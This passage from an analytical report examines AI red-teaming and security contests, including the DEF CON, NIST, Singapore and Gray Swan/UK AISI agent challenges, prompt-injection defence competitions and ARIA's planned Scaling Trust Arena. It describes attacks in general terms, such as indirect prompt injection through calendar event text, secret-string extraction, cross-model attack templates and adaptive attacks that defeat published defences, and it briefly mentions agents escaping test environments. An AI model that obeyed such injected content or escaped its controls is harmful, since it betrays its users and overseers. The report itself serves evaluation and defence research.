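For software, one team's findings serve as the marked fish. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

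*total = a × b ÷ m*

Suppose Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, including 20 that Team A also found. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50 different flaws, so about 10 should remain.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. The AI Cyber Challenge is a good test of the method because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. The first row below uses the two patching agents and counts correct repairs instead of flaws, but the principle is the same. The second compares the ordinary fuzzer with the combined results of the seven finalists, using DARPA's count of 54 flaws found.

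| Comparison | First | Second | Both | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval and Claude Code: flaws repaired | 31 | 33 | 28 | 37 | 63 |
| Ordinary fuzzer and all seven finalists: flaws found | 34 | 54 | 32 | 57 | 63 |

The agents repaired 36 different flaws between them, so the estimate was that only one remained, but there were 27 left. The agents had 28 repairs in common, whereas they would have had about 16 if they had succeeded independently. They repaired mostly the same flaws because those were the easy ones, much as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together on the difficult inputs.

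The second estimate again implies that about one flaw was left, when there were seven. Its total of 57 is much closer to the actual 63, but the fuzzer and the finalists had already found 56 different flaws between them. The finalists' systems also used fuzzers, which made the two searches more alike than they should have been.

When teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low, so it is safest to treat it as a minimum. But if two teams agreed to search different parts of a program, they would have few findings in common and the estimate would be far too high. Organisers should therefore record what each team searched as well as what it found.

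With AI models, judges must also decide when two findings are the same flaw. Two people may use differently worded prompts to get the same dangerous answer from a chatbot. If judges count each wording as a separate flaw, the teams' findings will barely overlap and the estimated number of flaws will be enormous. Counting every dangerous answer on a subject as one flaw will produce a large overlap, making it look as though nearly all the flaws have been found. The organisers would have to choose a rule before the contest, and no choice is obviously correct.

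The organisers can also make the estimate by treating the planted flaws as the marked fish. The finalists found 86 per cent of the planted flaws. If they found natural flaws at the same rate, the 25 they reported came from a total of about 29, so they missed about four.

This estimate of four remaining flaws across 24 projects, one of which has 4.9 million lines of code, is probably far too low. The organisers deliberately made some of the planted flaws easy to find, whereas many of the natural ones may have survived years of testing by the projects' own developers. The estimate also covers only flaws that can crash a program.

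## What have government-backed public red-teaming contests produced?

Public red-teaming contests have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks on AI models, and the biggest gave researchers a set of attacks for testing new models. There is much less public evidence that developers fixed the weaknesses. Red teaming is easy to turn into a contest, but failed attacks do not show that a model is safe.

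Governments have become more involved over time. In 2023 the White House mainly supported an event that others organised. By 2025 a British government institute was helping to pay for a contest, and government experts were helping to judge it.

### The DEF CON event of 2023

The first large event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, took place in August 2023 at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, which Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office, describes it as the first public red-teaming event for leading companies' language models.

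Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, and each winner received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation, show demographic bias or claim to be sentient.

The organisers counted 2,244 participants in their announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). According to their later report, partly reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, participants held more than 17,000 conversations in two and a half days. That is fewer than eight each on average, so few people can have explored any topic in depth.

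Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared the data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. They interpreted the data cautiously, describing their 2024 report as a preliminary exploration. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers said that public red teaming could not replace other safety measures, and the event had covered only text-based models.

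AI Village changed the goal at a later DEF CON. Entrants had to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safety rules), as the winner of the prize for best single submission explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This was a sensible change, because developers learn much less from a list of individual jailbreaks than from evidence of a general fault.

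### NIST's pilot and an unpublished report

In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. It was part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which is unrelated to the British funding agency ARIA. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the organisers enrolled 457 people.

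The participants attacked three language models. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Keeping a plot twist secret is similar to keeping a customer's records secret, but organisers can let the public try to extract spoilers without risk because spoilers are harmless.

The contest was one part of a wider pilot. NIST evaluated seven applications from five organisations through model testing, red teaming and field testing (Amironesei, Godil et al.). Annotators marked the conversations and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) concluded that expert judgements and testers' perceptions could be combined into indicators of how a system behaves. The pilot therefore mainly produced a way of measuring AI systems, and it did not name a winner among them.

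Humane Intelligence drew participants for a second exercise that October from the contest's 30 highest scorers. It took place in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Four model owners submitted office software that used generative AI, including a tool for making videos from text. Two teams tried to make the software produce six kinds of harmful output. They also judged whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI helped in planning the attacks.

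About 40 researchers found 139 new ways around AI safeguards in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the team wrote a report that was never released. The participant noted that this was in January 2025, the month the administration changed, but did not explicitly blame the change. This is only indirect evidence of political pressure, though it is well attested that the report was not published.

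Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 139 findings were serious, how many were variations on one method, or whether the owners fixed them. Other developers cannot learn from them either. An agency planning a contest could avoid this by committing to a publication date before anyone knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

### Singapore's two challenges

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the technology industry, held its first challenge with Humane Intelligence, on cultural stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an in-person event for 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and an online round with 308 participants. They tested four code-named models in English and regional languages.

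IMDA told participants to write like ordinary users, not attackers. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety. IMDA rewarded short exchanges because it wanted to turn them into a benchmark. At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them (60 per cent) as biased. Of the accepted responses, 86 per cent took only one prompt.

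The participants brought knowledge that a developer's own testers might lack. Indian participants, for example, tested for caste stereotypes. Vietnamese participants suggested testing for bias against the young, because older people generally get more respect in Vietnam.

The comparison between languages is less convincing. The annotators accepted 67 per cent of flagged responses in regional languages and 49 per cent in English, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged the regional ones, so stricter judging in English could explain part of the gap. The percentages also exclude responses that nobody flagged, so they do not measure how often the models were biased. They cannot be used to rank the models either, because participants gave each model different prompts.

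For the second challenge, in January 2026, IMDA chose a task that a computer could mark. It invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to attack seven simulated applications, each with a secret string of characters hidden inside. Participants scored by extracting the string and submitting it. They had three hours to attempt every application in English and in a regional language, and the prizes were small tokens. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

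| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in a model's grasp of a language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Disguising words so that filters miss them | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to social or cultural norms | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that the applications were far more secure in English. That was true for attacks using disguised words, but appeals to social norms worked better in English, and the last type of attack worked about equally well in English and the regional languages. The regional versions were also translations of the English ones, so participants who had solved one version may have found the other easier.

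### The agent challenge of 2025

The largest of these events tested AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a database. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers, including some that were still unreleased. The organisers hid the models' names and introduced new tasks every week.

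Each of the 44 tasks had a simulated job for the agent, a set of rules and a goal for the participant. In a direct attack, the participant talked to the agent. One task was to persuade an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. In an indirect attack, the participant used prompt injection. For example, a user asked a calendar assistant to find a local event for the weekend, and the participant wrote one of the event descriptions. The goal was to make the assistant delete all the user's appointments for the year.

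The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the $171,800 was to be divided:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most successful attacks, by week and overall | $86,000 |
| A share for every successful attack, up to a limit | $45,000 |
| First to complete a week's tasks against a particular model | $25,800 |
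| Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused | $10,000 |
| First successful attack by a newcomer | $5,000 |

A participant could score only once for each task on each model, which removed the incentive to submit the same trick repeatedly. The $10,000 for wrongly refused requests served the same purpose as the availability score in 2016. However, all the money went to attackers, and developers whose models resisted well won nothing.

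Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. The prize money came to less than $3 per success, but that figure excludes the cost of building and running the contest.

Researchers from Gray Swan and the UK institute analysed the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Their main measure was successes as a share of user sessions, which gives a higher figure than the share of attempts:

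| Goal of the attack | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, which were not the same for both, but the gap is large for every goal that had both kinds of attack. The gap is worrying because the victim of an indirect attack may have done nothing unusual.

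#### Differences between models

Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models, but participants found successful attacks against every model on every task. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, with many exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust.

The contest's success rates are an imperfect way to rank the models. Participants chose which models to attack and how long to persist, so the models did not all face the same test. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had practiced for weeks, and the researchers warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. The rules also banned automated tools, so the results cover only attacks typed by hand, while a real attacker could use software to try thousands of variations.

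#### Attacks that carried over

To find out whether the models shared weaknesses, the researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others, and many worked. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked particularly well on weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

Some attacks also worked on many tasks with only small changes. One template, in which an attacker only had to fill in the harmful request, succeeded on 58 per cent of the tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A single attack could therefore compromise every agent at a company that runs several as a safeguard.

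The researchers then used about 4,700 of the successful attacks to build a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per task, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of tasks. With ten attacks per task, the rate for most models approached 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini failed in the same way, even though neither had been in the contest.

The figure of nearly 100 per cent is evidence that an attacker with a modest collection of old attacks could probably find one that worked on a new model of that period. It does not estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on at least one model and counted a task as failed if any of the ten succeeded. Developers have since replaced most of the models.

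### The 2026 successors

Gray Swan's next large study focused on indirect attacks. Attackers tried to hijack the agent and keep its user from noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked on the study with the UK institute, Gray Swan and several developers. NIST describes such contests as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

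The organisers made the comparison between models fairer by giving the models different code names for each participant and listing them alphabetically by those names. This made the first model on the list, which was also the default choice, effectively random. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) also reports that duplicate attacks on the same model and task were removed. The method detects only exact copies, so an attack with one word changed would still count as new.

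The results cannot show whether agents became more secure between the two contests, because the second had different tasks, models and attackers. Organisers could measure progress by keeping a few tasks secret and reusing them each year, with the same old model included for comparison.

The contest has since become a regular event, with five rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software customers use. This should be a more realistic test than a simulated calendar, because commercial products may have safeguards outside the model and connections to other software that create new weaknesses.

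### How reliable was the judging?

The contests used human annotators, AI graders and simple programs, each with different weaknesses.

| Contest | Who or what judged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2024 | Human annotators | People disagree about what counts as harmful bias |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Programs and AI graders, with appeals to humans | Some attacks met the rules only technically |
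| Singapore, 2026 | Exact match with a secret string | A partial leak earns nothing |

There are no directly comparable error rates. In Singapore in 2024, annotators rejected or disputed about 40 per cent of the responses participants flagged, but this measures disagreement, and the participants may sometimes have been right. In one case, a model suggested that a man from Bihar look for a partner in cities in Bihar. The participant called this biased, but IMDA thought the suggestion might reflect a common preference. Some annotators wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

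Another difficulty was that some prompts forced a model to choose between two groups. When a participant asked which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, the model may have picked the first one mentioned. Organisers could check by asking again with the order reversed. If the answer changes, it probably reflects the order of the groups rather than a prejudice.

In the agent challenge, a program could check whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, such as changing another user's record. For less exact goals, three AI models voted on whether the attack had succeeded. A participant whose attack failed these checks could appeal to a stronger AI model and then to a human expert at the UK institute. Experts from the UK and US institutes helped calibrate the AI judges.

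These appeals could correct only wrong rejections, because participants had no reason to challenge a wrong acceptance. The researchers checked some of the accepted attacks by hand and found several that should have failed. One task was to make an agent speak French against its instructions. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times, and the judges accepted the result.

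In one case, an agent selling insulin had to obey a legal limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it knowingly overcharge. One participant convinced the agent that the vials were ten times stronger than usual, so that $350 seemed a fair price. The researchers count this as a judging error because the agent did not know it was breaking the rule. A pharmacy would probably still call it a security failure. Organisers have to decide beforehand whether they are testing an agent's intentions or the results of its actions.

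Small judging errors matter when successful attacks are rare. If judges wrongly accepted 1 per cent of failed attacks in a contest with 1.8 million attempts, they would record about 17,000 false successes, more than a quarter of the total successes recorded in the agent challenge. The same error rate would also make models look more alike. If attacks on one model really succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time and attacks on another 5 per cent, the judges would record about 1.5 and 6 per cent, reducing a tenfold difference to a fourfold one.

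A vote among three judges reduces errors if the judges make different mistakes. If each independently accepts 10 per cent of failed attacks, at least two will do so in only 2.8 per cent of cases:

*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028*

But AI judges may all miss the same trick. Some participants supplied the prohibited content in coded form and had the agent decode it, and some of the AI judges failed to notice. The researchers selected attacks for the benchmark with a stricter judge, which was told to give a low score when in doubt. They graded the benchmark with o4-mini, which was also one of the models being tested. It would have been safer to use a model that wasn't being tested and to check a random sample by hand.

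Singapore avoided most of these arguments in 2026 by using secret strings, because nobody has to interpret an exact match. However, this method defined failure more narrowly. In one attempt, an application refused to reveal its password, "sunflower", but hinted that it was something a gardener might grow, and IMDA recorded the result as "no leak". Exact matching also cannot detect bias or bad medical advice, for which no secret string exists.

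### Repairs, measurements or awareness?

The clearest result of the DEF CON event was greater awareness, as thousands of people tried to break the models and officials and legislators received the data. CyberScoop judged that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and showed how hard it would be to build a red-teaming industry. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* noted that stories about misbehaving chatbots rarely show how common the problem is, and said the organisers' report offered a fresh perspective without claiming a definitive answer.

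Kennedy and colleagues make a broader case for public contests, arguing that a company's own testers may be too few or too similar and may look only for harms the company has already listed. They say a public contest brings in people who know how a system will be used and helps small firms that cannot afford a red team. Singapore's 2024 challenge supports the first point fairly well. Kennedy and colleagues also accept that red teaming is "not a silver bullet".

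The evidence that these contests improved measurement is stronger after 2025, since researchers can run the same collection of attacks on many models. The evidence that they led to repairs is much weaker. Gray Swan told participants that they were "directly helping the labs secure their models", and the developers who funded the prizes presumably wanted to use the results. IMDA's 2026 report recommends specific repairs, such as testing the same prompt repeatedly and training safeguards separately for each language. But the contests' published results count attacks rather than repairs, whereas DARPA could report how many planted flaws the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge had patched.

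The UK institute and Gray Swan could fill this gap cheaply by rerunning the successful attacks on each developer's models six months later and publishing the share that still worked. Their tests of how attacks carried over between models cost only about $1,000 in model use. The organisers would have to keep the attacks private, as they plan to do with the benchmark, because a developer could otherwise train a model to recognise those particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

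## Can a contest reward defences that survive new attacks?

A contest with live attackers tests a defence far better than a fixed set of attacks does, but it can show only that the defence survived the attacks people tried. In a 2024 contest that gave prizes to both defenders and attackers, the attackers broke every defence at least once. Britain is planning a much larger contest of this kind, the Scaling Trust Arena, but it did not open in autumn 2026 as scheduled.

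### One defence, three success rates

Meta SecAlign is a language model whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. They reported that only 2 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, tested it on attacks that people had written against other models in a contest, and 32 per cent succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then tested the model on AgentDojo again, using an adaptive attack that succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The 32 per cent figure comes from different tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the other two.

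Fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are. They usually use attacks that worked on older models. Developers often build the defence using similar attacks, so the test partly measures how well it handles attacks it was designed to stop. Fixed tests also leave out a real attacker's ability to study a failed attack and try something else.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke most of a set of recent defences against images altered to fool a classifier. They reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many of the defences had merely hidden the signal that standard attack programs follow. Carlini also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which argues that researchers now test language-model defences less rigorously than they tested image defences a decade ago.

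Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Filters that look for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
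| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Each defence faced the tests from its own original paper, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences. All 12 defences failed even though they used very different techniques, though this does not prove that every defence would fail.

Secrecy helped only a little. One of the hidden checks, MELON, failed to stop 76 per cent of attacks from a program that had no information about it. The figure rose to 95 per cent when the program had full details.

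The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of the tests, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Because this compares a crowd with one program, it does not show that a typical person beats the program. It is still a good argument for a public contest, which can recruit many people.

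A reasonable objection to this kind of test is that an owner may be happy with a defence that makes attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much that would cost. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they would not count a defence as secure if it can be beaten with a day's work on ordinary rented hardware.

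### The player who moves last has the advantage

A contest between attackers and defenders is a two-player game. Let *s(d, a)* be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. A user wants to know how the defence does against the best attack:

*true weakness of d = highest s(d, a) over all possible attacks*

A contest observes only part of this:

*measured weakness of d = highest s(d, a) over the attacks that entrants tried*

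Apart from chance variation, a test can never overestimate a defence's weakness, so any error makes the defence look better than it is. Such errors can also make the wrong defence win, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Result against the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Defence B | 85% | 5% | 85% |
| Defence C | 30% | 35% | 35% |

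If the organisers test only with attack 1, Defence A wins easily, even though it is the worst of the three against an attacker who can choose either attack. Defence C should win, but it looks mediocre against either attack alone.

The order of play matters as well. A developer who knows which attack is coming can pick Defence A for attack 1 and Defence B for attack 2, so the success rate never goes above 5 per cent. A developer who has to commit first can do no better than 35 per cent, by choosing Defence C. In general, moving last never hurts:

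*highest over a of [lowest over d of s(d, a)] ≤ lowest over d of [highest over a of s(d, a)]*

In a fixed test with published attacks, the defender moves last, but once a product is on sale, the attacker does. A contest should therefore freeze the defences before the attackers begin.

Live attackers also have to attack every entry, because otherwise a defence could win just because few teams attacked it. Suppose one team in 20 is good enough to break a certain defence. The defence has a 25 per cent chance of surviving if 27 teams attack it, but a 60 per cent chance if only ten do.

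### The 2024 contest at SaTML

The clearest example of a paired contest took place at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Teams first built defences to stop a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, from revealing a six-character secret, and then attacked one another's defences (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). A defending team could write instructions for the model, add a short program that altered its answers, and have a language model edit the result.

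Before the attacks began, the organisers checked that each defended model could still handle ordinary requests, which ruled out models that refused everything. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44.

Attackers could practise as much as they liked against a defence with random secrets. They then had a limited number of scored attempts to extract its real secret. The best defence was the one the fewest attackers broke, and the best attack extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. The top three in each category won cash and a travel grant.

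The attackers broke all 44 defences without being told how they worked. Only 4 per cent of the 137,063 conversations revealed a secret, and that figure alone would have made the defences look strong. But on average, about 27 teams attacked each defence, including during practice, and about 14 of them got a secret out of it at least once. The count by team is more informative for an owner who loses everything the first time a secret leaks.

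Attackers can also spread their effort unevenly. With 65 attacking teams and 44 defences, 2,860 pairings were possible, but only 1,186 took place. A rule that favours the defence with the fewest successful attackers may therefore partly reward defences that few teams tried to break. Organisers could instead pick the top five or so defences after a first round and have every team attack them.

All three winning defences included fake secrets as decoys. The decoys worked for a while, but many attackers expected other teams to have thought of the same tricks they had, and were usually right. Two of the three winning defence teams also produced winning attacks, which suggests that a contest for defenders should be open to skilled attackers.

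The contest therefore identified the best of 44 defences, but its organisers could not recommend even that one for protecting a real secret. An agency that wanted a usable product would need to set a minimum standard as well as rank the entries, and to reserve the right to keep the prize if no entry met the standard, as DARPA kept its prize after the 2004 desert race.

### Stronger defences halfway through

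Researchers from Microsoft and several other institutions organised LLMail-Inject, a contest in which the defences could change while it was running. The organisers supplied all the defences and entrants could only attack, so the contest was not fully two-sided. Entrants wrote an email to the user of a simulated AI assistant, and succeeded if the assistant sent an unauthorised message to a particular address. A program could check whether it had done so.

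The organisers told participants which defences they faced and set each detection program to flag fewer than 5 per cent of harmless messages. This limit served the same purpose as the utility check at SaTML. Attackers earned more for solving harder versions of the task and for solving them early, which gave them a reason to work on the strongest defences.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 621 participants, who made 370,724 attempts. The organisers then strengthened the defences and opened a second phase, in which 218 more people made 90,916 attempts. The organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close rewordings of them, so participants had to find new attacks.

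Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 208,095 different attack emails over both phases. About 29,000 made the assistant send the message, but only about 3,000 also got past the defence. Programs that classified the text caught 60–68 per cent of attacks. A language model that the organisers asked to look for attacks caught 99.4 per cent, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it. That is a real improvement, but about six in every thousand similar attacks would still get through, and sending another thousand emails costs very little.

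Combining several defences also reduced attack success considerably, but Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against combined filters. The two results are compatible, because extra layers can make an attack much harder without making it impossible. A contest would capture this difference if it recorded the number of attempts, but not if it scored each defence only as broken or unbroken.

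Attackers had fewer successes in the second phase, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the stronger defences. The second phase was also shorter, had fewer participants and left out two of the four versions of the task.

Such contests still award most of their money to attackers, as the 2025 agent red-teaming challenge did. Kahn reported in October that Gray Swan was offering another $300,000 for ways to break leading companies' models (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

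### Britain's Scaling Trust Arena

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs a programme called Scaling Trust. It has a budget of £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another on people's behalf. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page, the central contest will take place in a physical space in the UK, where AI agents will run small organisations by trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. ARIA wants to pay both the teams that compete to run successful organisations and the teams that expose weaknesses in them.

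The Arena had not opened by late 2026. ARIA published its *Request for Proposal* (2026) in March to find a company to build the Arena, with public testing planned from July and a full launch in October. An archived notice on ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page gives the third quarter of 2026 as the opening date. ARIA now expects to open it in early 2027 and has published an initial specification for comment. Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design are building it with ARIA.

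A change of plan may explain part of the delay. In March, ARIA planned to start with a digital contest, then move to simulations of the physical world, and later to real hardware. In the current description, the contest starts with machines and real sales.

#### How it should work

ARIA's plans from early 2026 include two kinds of test. A benchmark is a test that anyone can download and one agent can take alone. A challenge brings several agents together, each with a task and a security policy, which is a list of things it must not do. For example, one agent might have to negotiate a purchase without revealing its owner's maximum price. A standard participant scores for completing its task and keeping to its policy. A red-team agent's only aim is to make another agent break its policy.

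In a shared economy, an agent's score depends partly on which other agents it meets. A shop that trades with honest, competent partners will probably do better than an equally good shop surrounded by attackers. ARIA plans to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. If it kept these unchanged, every team would face at least some of the same opponents, and seasons would be easier to compare. ARIA may also run a challenge several times to reduce the effect of luck.

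The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, split between the active challenges, and £1 million for each season. If a season lasts a year, that comes to £2 million a year. ARIA also set aside about £10 million over three years to build and run the Arena, or more than £3 million a year, so the Arena would probably cost more than the prizes.

ARIA planned to record the results every quarter while letting people take part continuously. That could again give an advantage to whoever moves last, because a team could update its agent the night before the results count and attackers would not have had time to study the new version. ARIA could prevent this by freezing the agents a few weeks before each deadline and letting the red teams keep attacking them.

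The organisers also have to protect the contest itself. ARIA's list of threats includes agents that escape from the test environment, entrants who steal a rival's code and teams that register many false identities to distort the rankings.

#### Who decides when the rules change?

ARIA could add or retire challenges every quarter, and might limit computing power or the models that teams may use. Any of these changes could decide who wins. In February, ARIA's *Programme Thesis* (2026) therefore proposed a Challenge Oversight Board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to rule on changes. A month later, the request for proposals described a Safety Oversight Committee that would give independent opinions, rather than rulings, on rule changes, the disclosure of flaws and challenges that might encourage dangerous abilities. ARIA would keep control over which challenges to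 run.

Independence matters because ARIA also funds some of the likely entrants. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven active projects on tools, including a University of Edinburgh project on agents that reason about security. ARIA expects the resulting tools and agents to compete in the Arena. Like DARPA, ARIA combines grants with prizes, but an outside team that loses to a grant holder after a rule change would have reason to complain. The February plan offered computing credits and equipment to smaller teams, but in March ARIA said it did not aim to guarantee fairness across hardware or computing budgets.

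Another ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, has funded attackers and defenders without a prize. A 2026 funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team building cyber defences and £2–3 million to a team to attack them. Paying attackers in advance ensures that someone competent will examine every defence, which a contest cannot guarantee.

The Arena is mainly a contest in AI security. ARIA treats cooperation between agents as separate from making an agent follow its owner's wishes, and hopes to make progress on cooperation even with badly aligned agents. A winning agent could be very hard for outsiders to manipulate and still pursue the wrong goal.

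### How should an agent that refuses everything score?

ARIA wants to score both utility, meaning how well an agent completes its tasks, and security, meaning how well it keeps to its policy. It points out that an agent that never deals with anyone will never leak anything. It plans to plot the two scores on a graph, with cost and performance across different challenges as secondary measures. A graph is a good way to present the results, but it does not determine who should get the £1 million.

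In this invented example, four agents each receive 100 ordinary tasks and face 100 attacks. Utility is the share of tasks completed, and security is the share of attacks resisted.

| Agent | Utility | Security | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Cautious | 50% | 98% | 74% | 49% |
| Balanced | 75% | 85% | 80% | 63.8% |
| Bold | 98% | 64% | 81% | 62.7% |

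None of the four beats another on both scores. Even the Refuser isn't beaten on both, because none of the others is as secure. Organisers therefore need some way to weigh one score against the other.

Bold wins if the security and utility scores are averaged, but averaging is a poor rule because it gives half marks to an agent that does nothing. Multiplying the scores, as the organisers did with availability in 2016, gives the Refuser zero and makes Balanced the winner. But multiplying also penalises a fall in security from 80 to 40 per cent as much as the same fall in utility, and few owners would consider the two equally bad.

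A minimum standard is easier to explain. If the organisers require at least 50 per cent utility and then rank the qualifying agents by security, a method close to SaTML's, Cautious wins. If they raise the minimum to 60 per cent, Balanced wins. Teams will aim just above the minimum, so the organisers should base it on what users need.

The organisers could also put a price on failure. If a successful attack costs as much as *c* completed tasks are worth, then:

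*value = tasks completed − c × successful attacks*

With the numbers above, Bold is worth 98 − 36*c* and Cautious 50 − 2*c*. Bold ranks first if *c* is below about 1.1, Balanced between 1.1 and 1.9, and Cautious between 1.9 and 25. Above 25, every agent except the Refuser does more harm than good, which is a sensible result because an owner in that position should not use any of those agents.

These limits depend on how often attacks happen. If there were one attack for every 100 tasks instead of one for every task, each limit would be 100 times higher, and Cautious would win when the harm from an attack equalled the value of about 190 to 2,500 tasks. Since *c* also depends on the agent's job, a general contest might fairly have a different winner for each use.

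The organisers could also split the prize. On a graph of utility against security, each agent covers a rectangle from zero to its two scores, and the organisers could pay each team for the area that only its agent covers. Bold would receive about 56 per cent of the money, Cautious 25 per cent and Balanced 20 per cent. The Refuser would get nothing, because its rectangle has no area. This rewards teams for combinations of utility and security that nobody else offers, but two excellent agents with nearly identical scores would each earn almost nothing.

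All these rules rely on a security score that is likely to fall as attackers learn more. ARIA wants teams to publish their work after they compete, and in February it proposed open release after 60 days by default, with exceptions for safety. Attackers could then study the winning agent in detail. ARIA could pay half of the season prize immediately and the other half only if the agent keeps its score against red teams that have read its code.

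## Can a contest reward proof that a system is safe?

A contest can reward a proof of safety if somebody can state exactly what "safe" means for the system. Two annual competitions already do this for ordinary programs and for small neural networks. Neither comes close to handling large language models, and nobody has written a specification for most of what people want from such a model.

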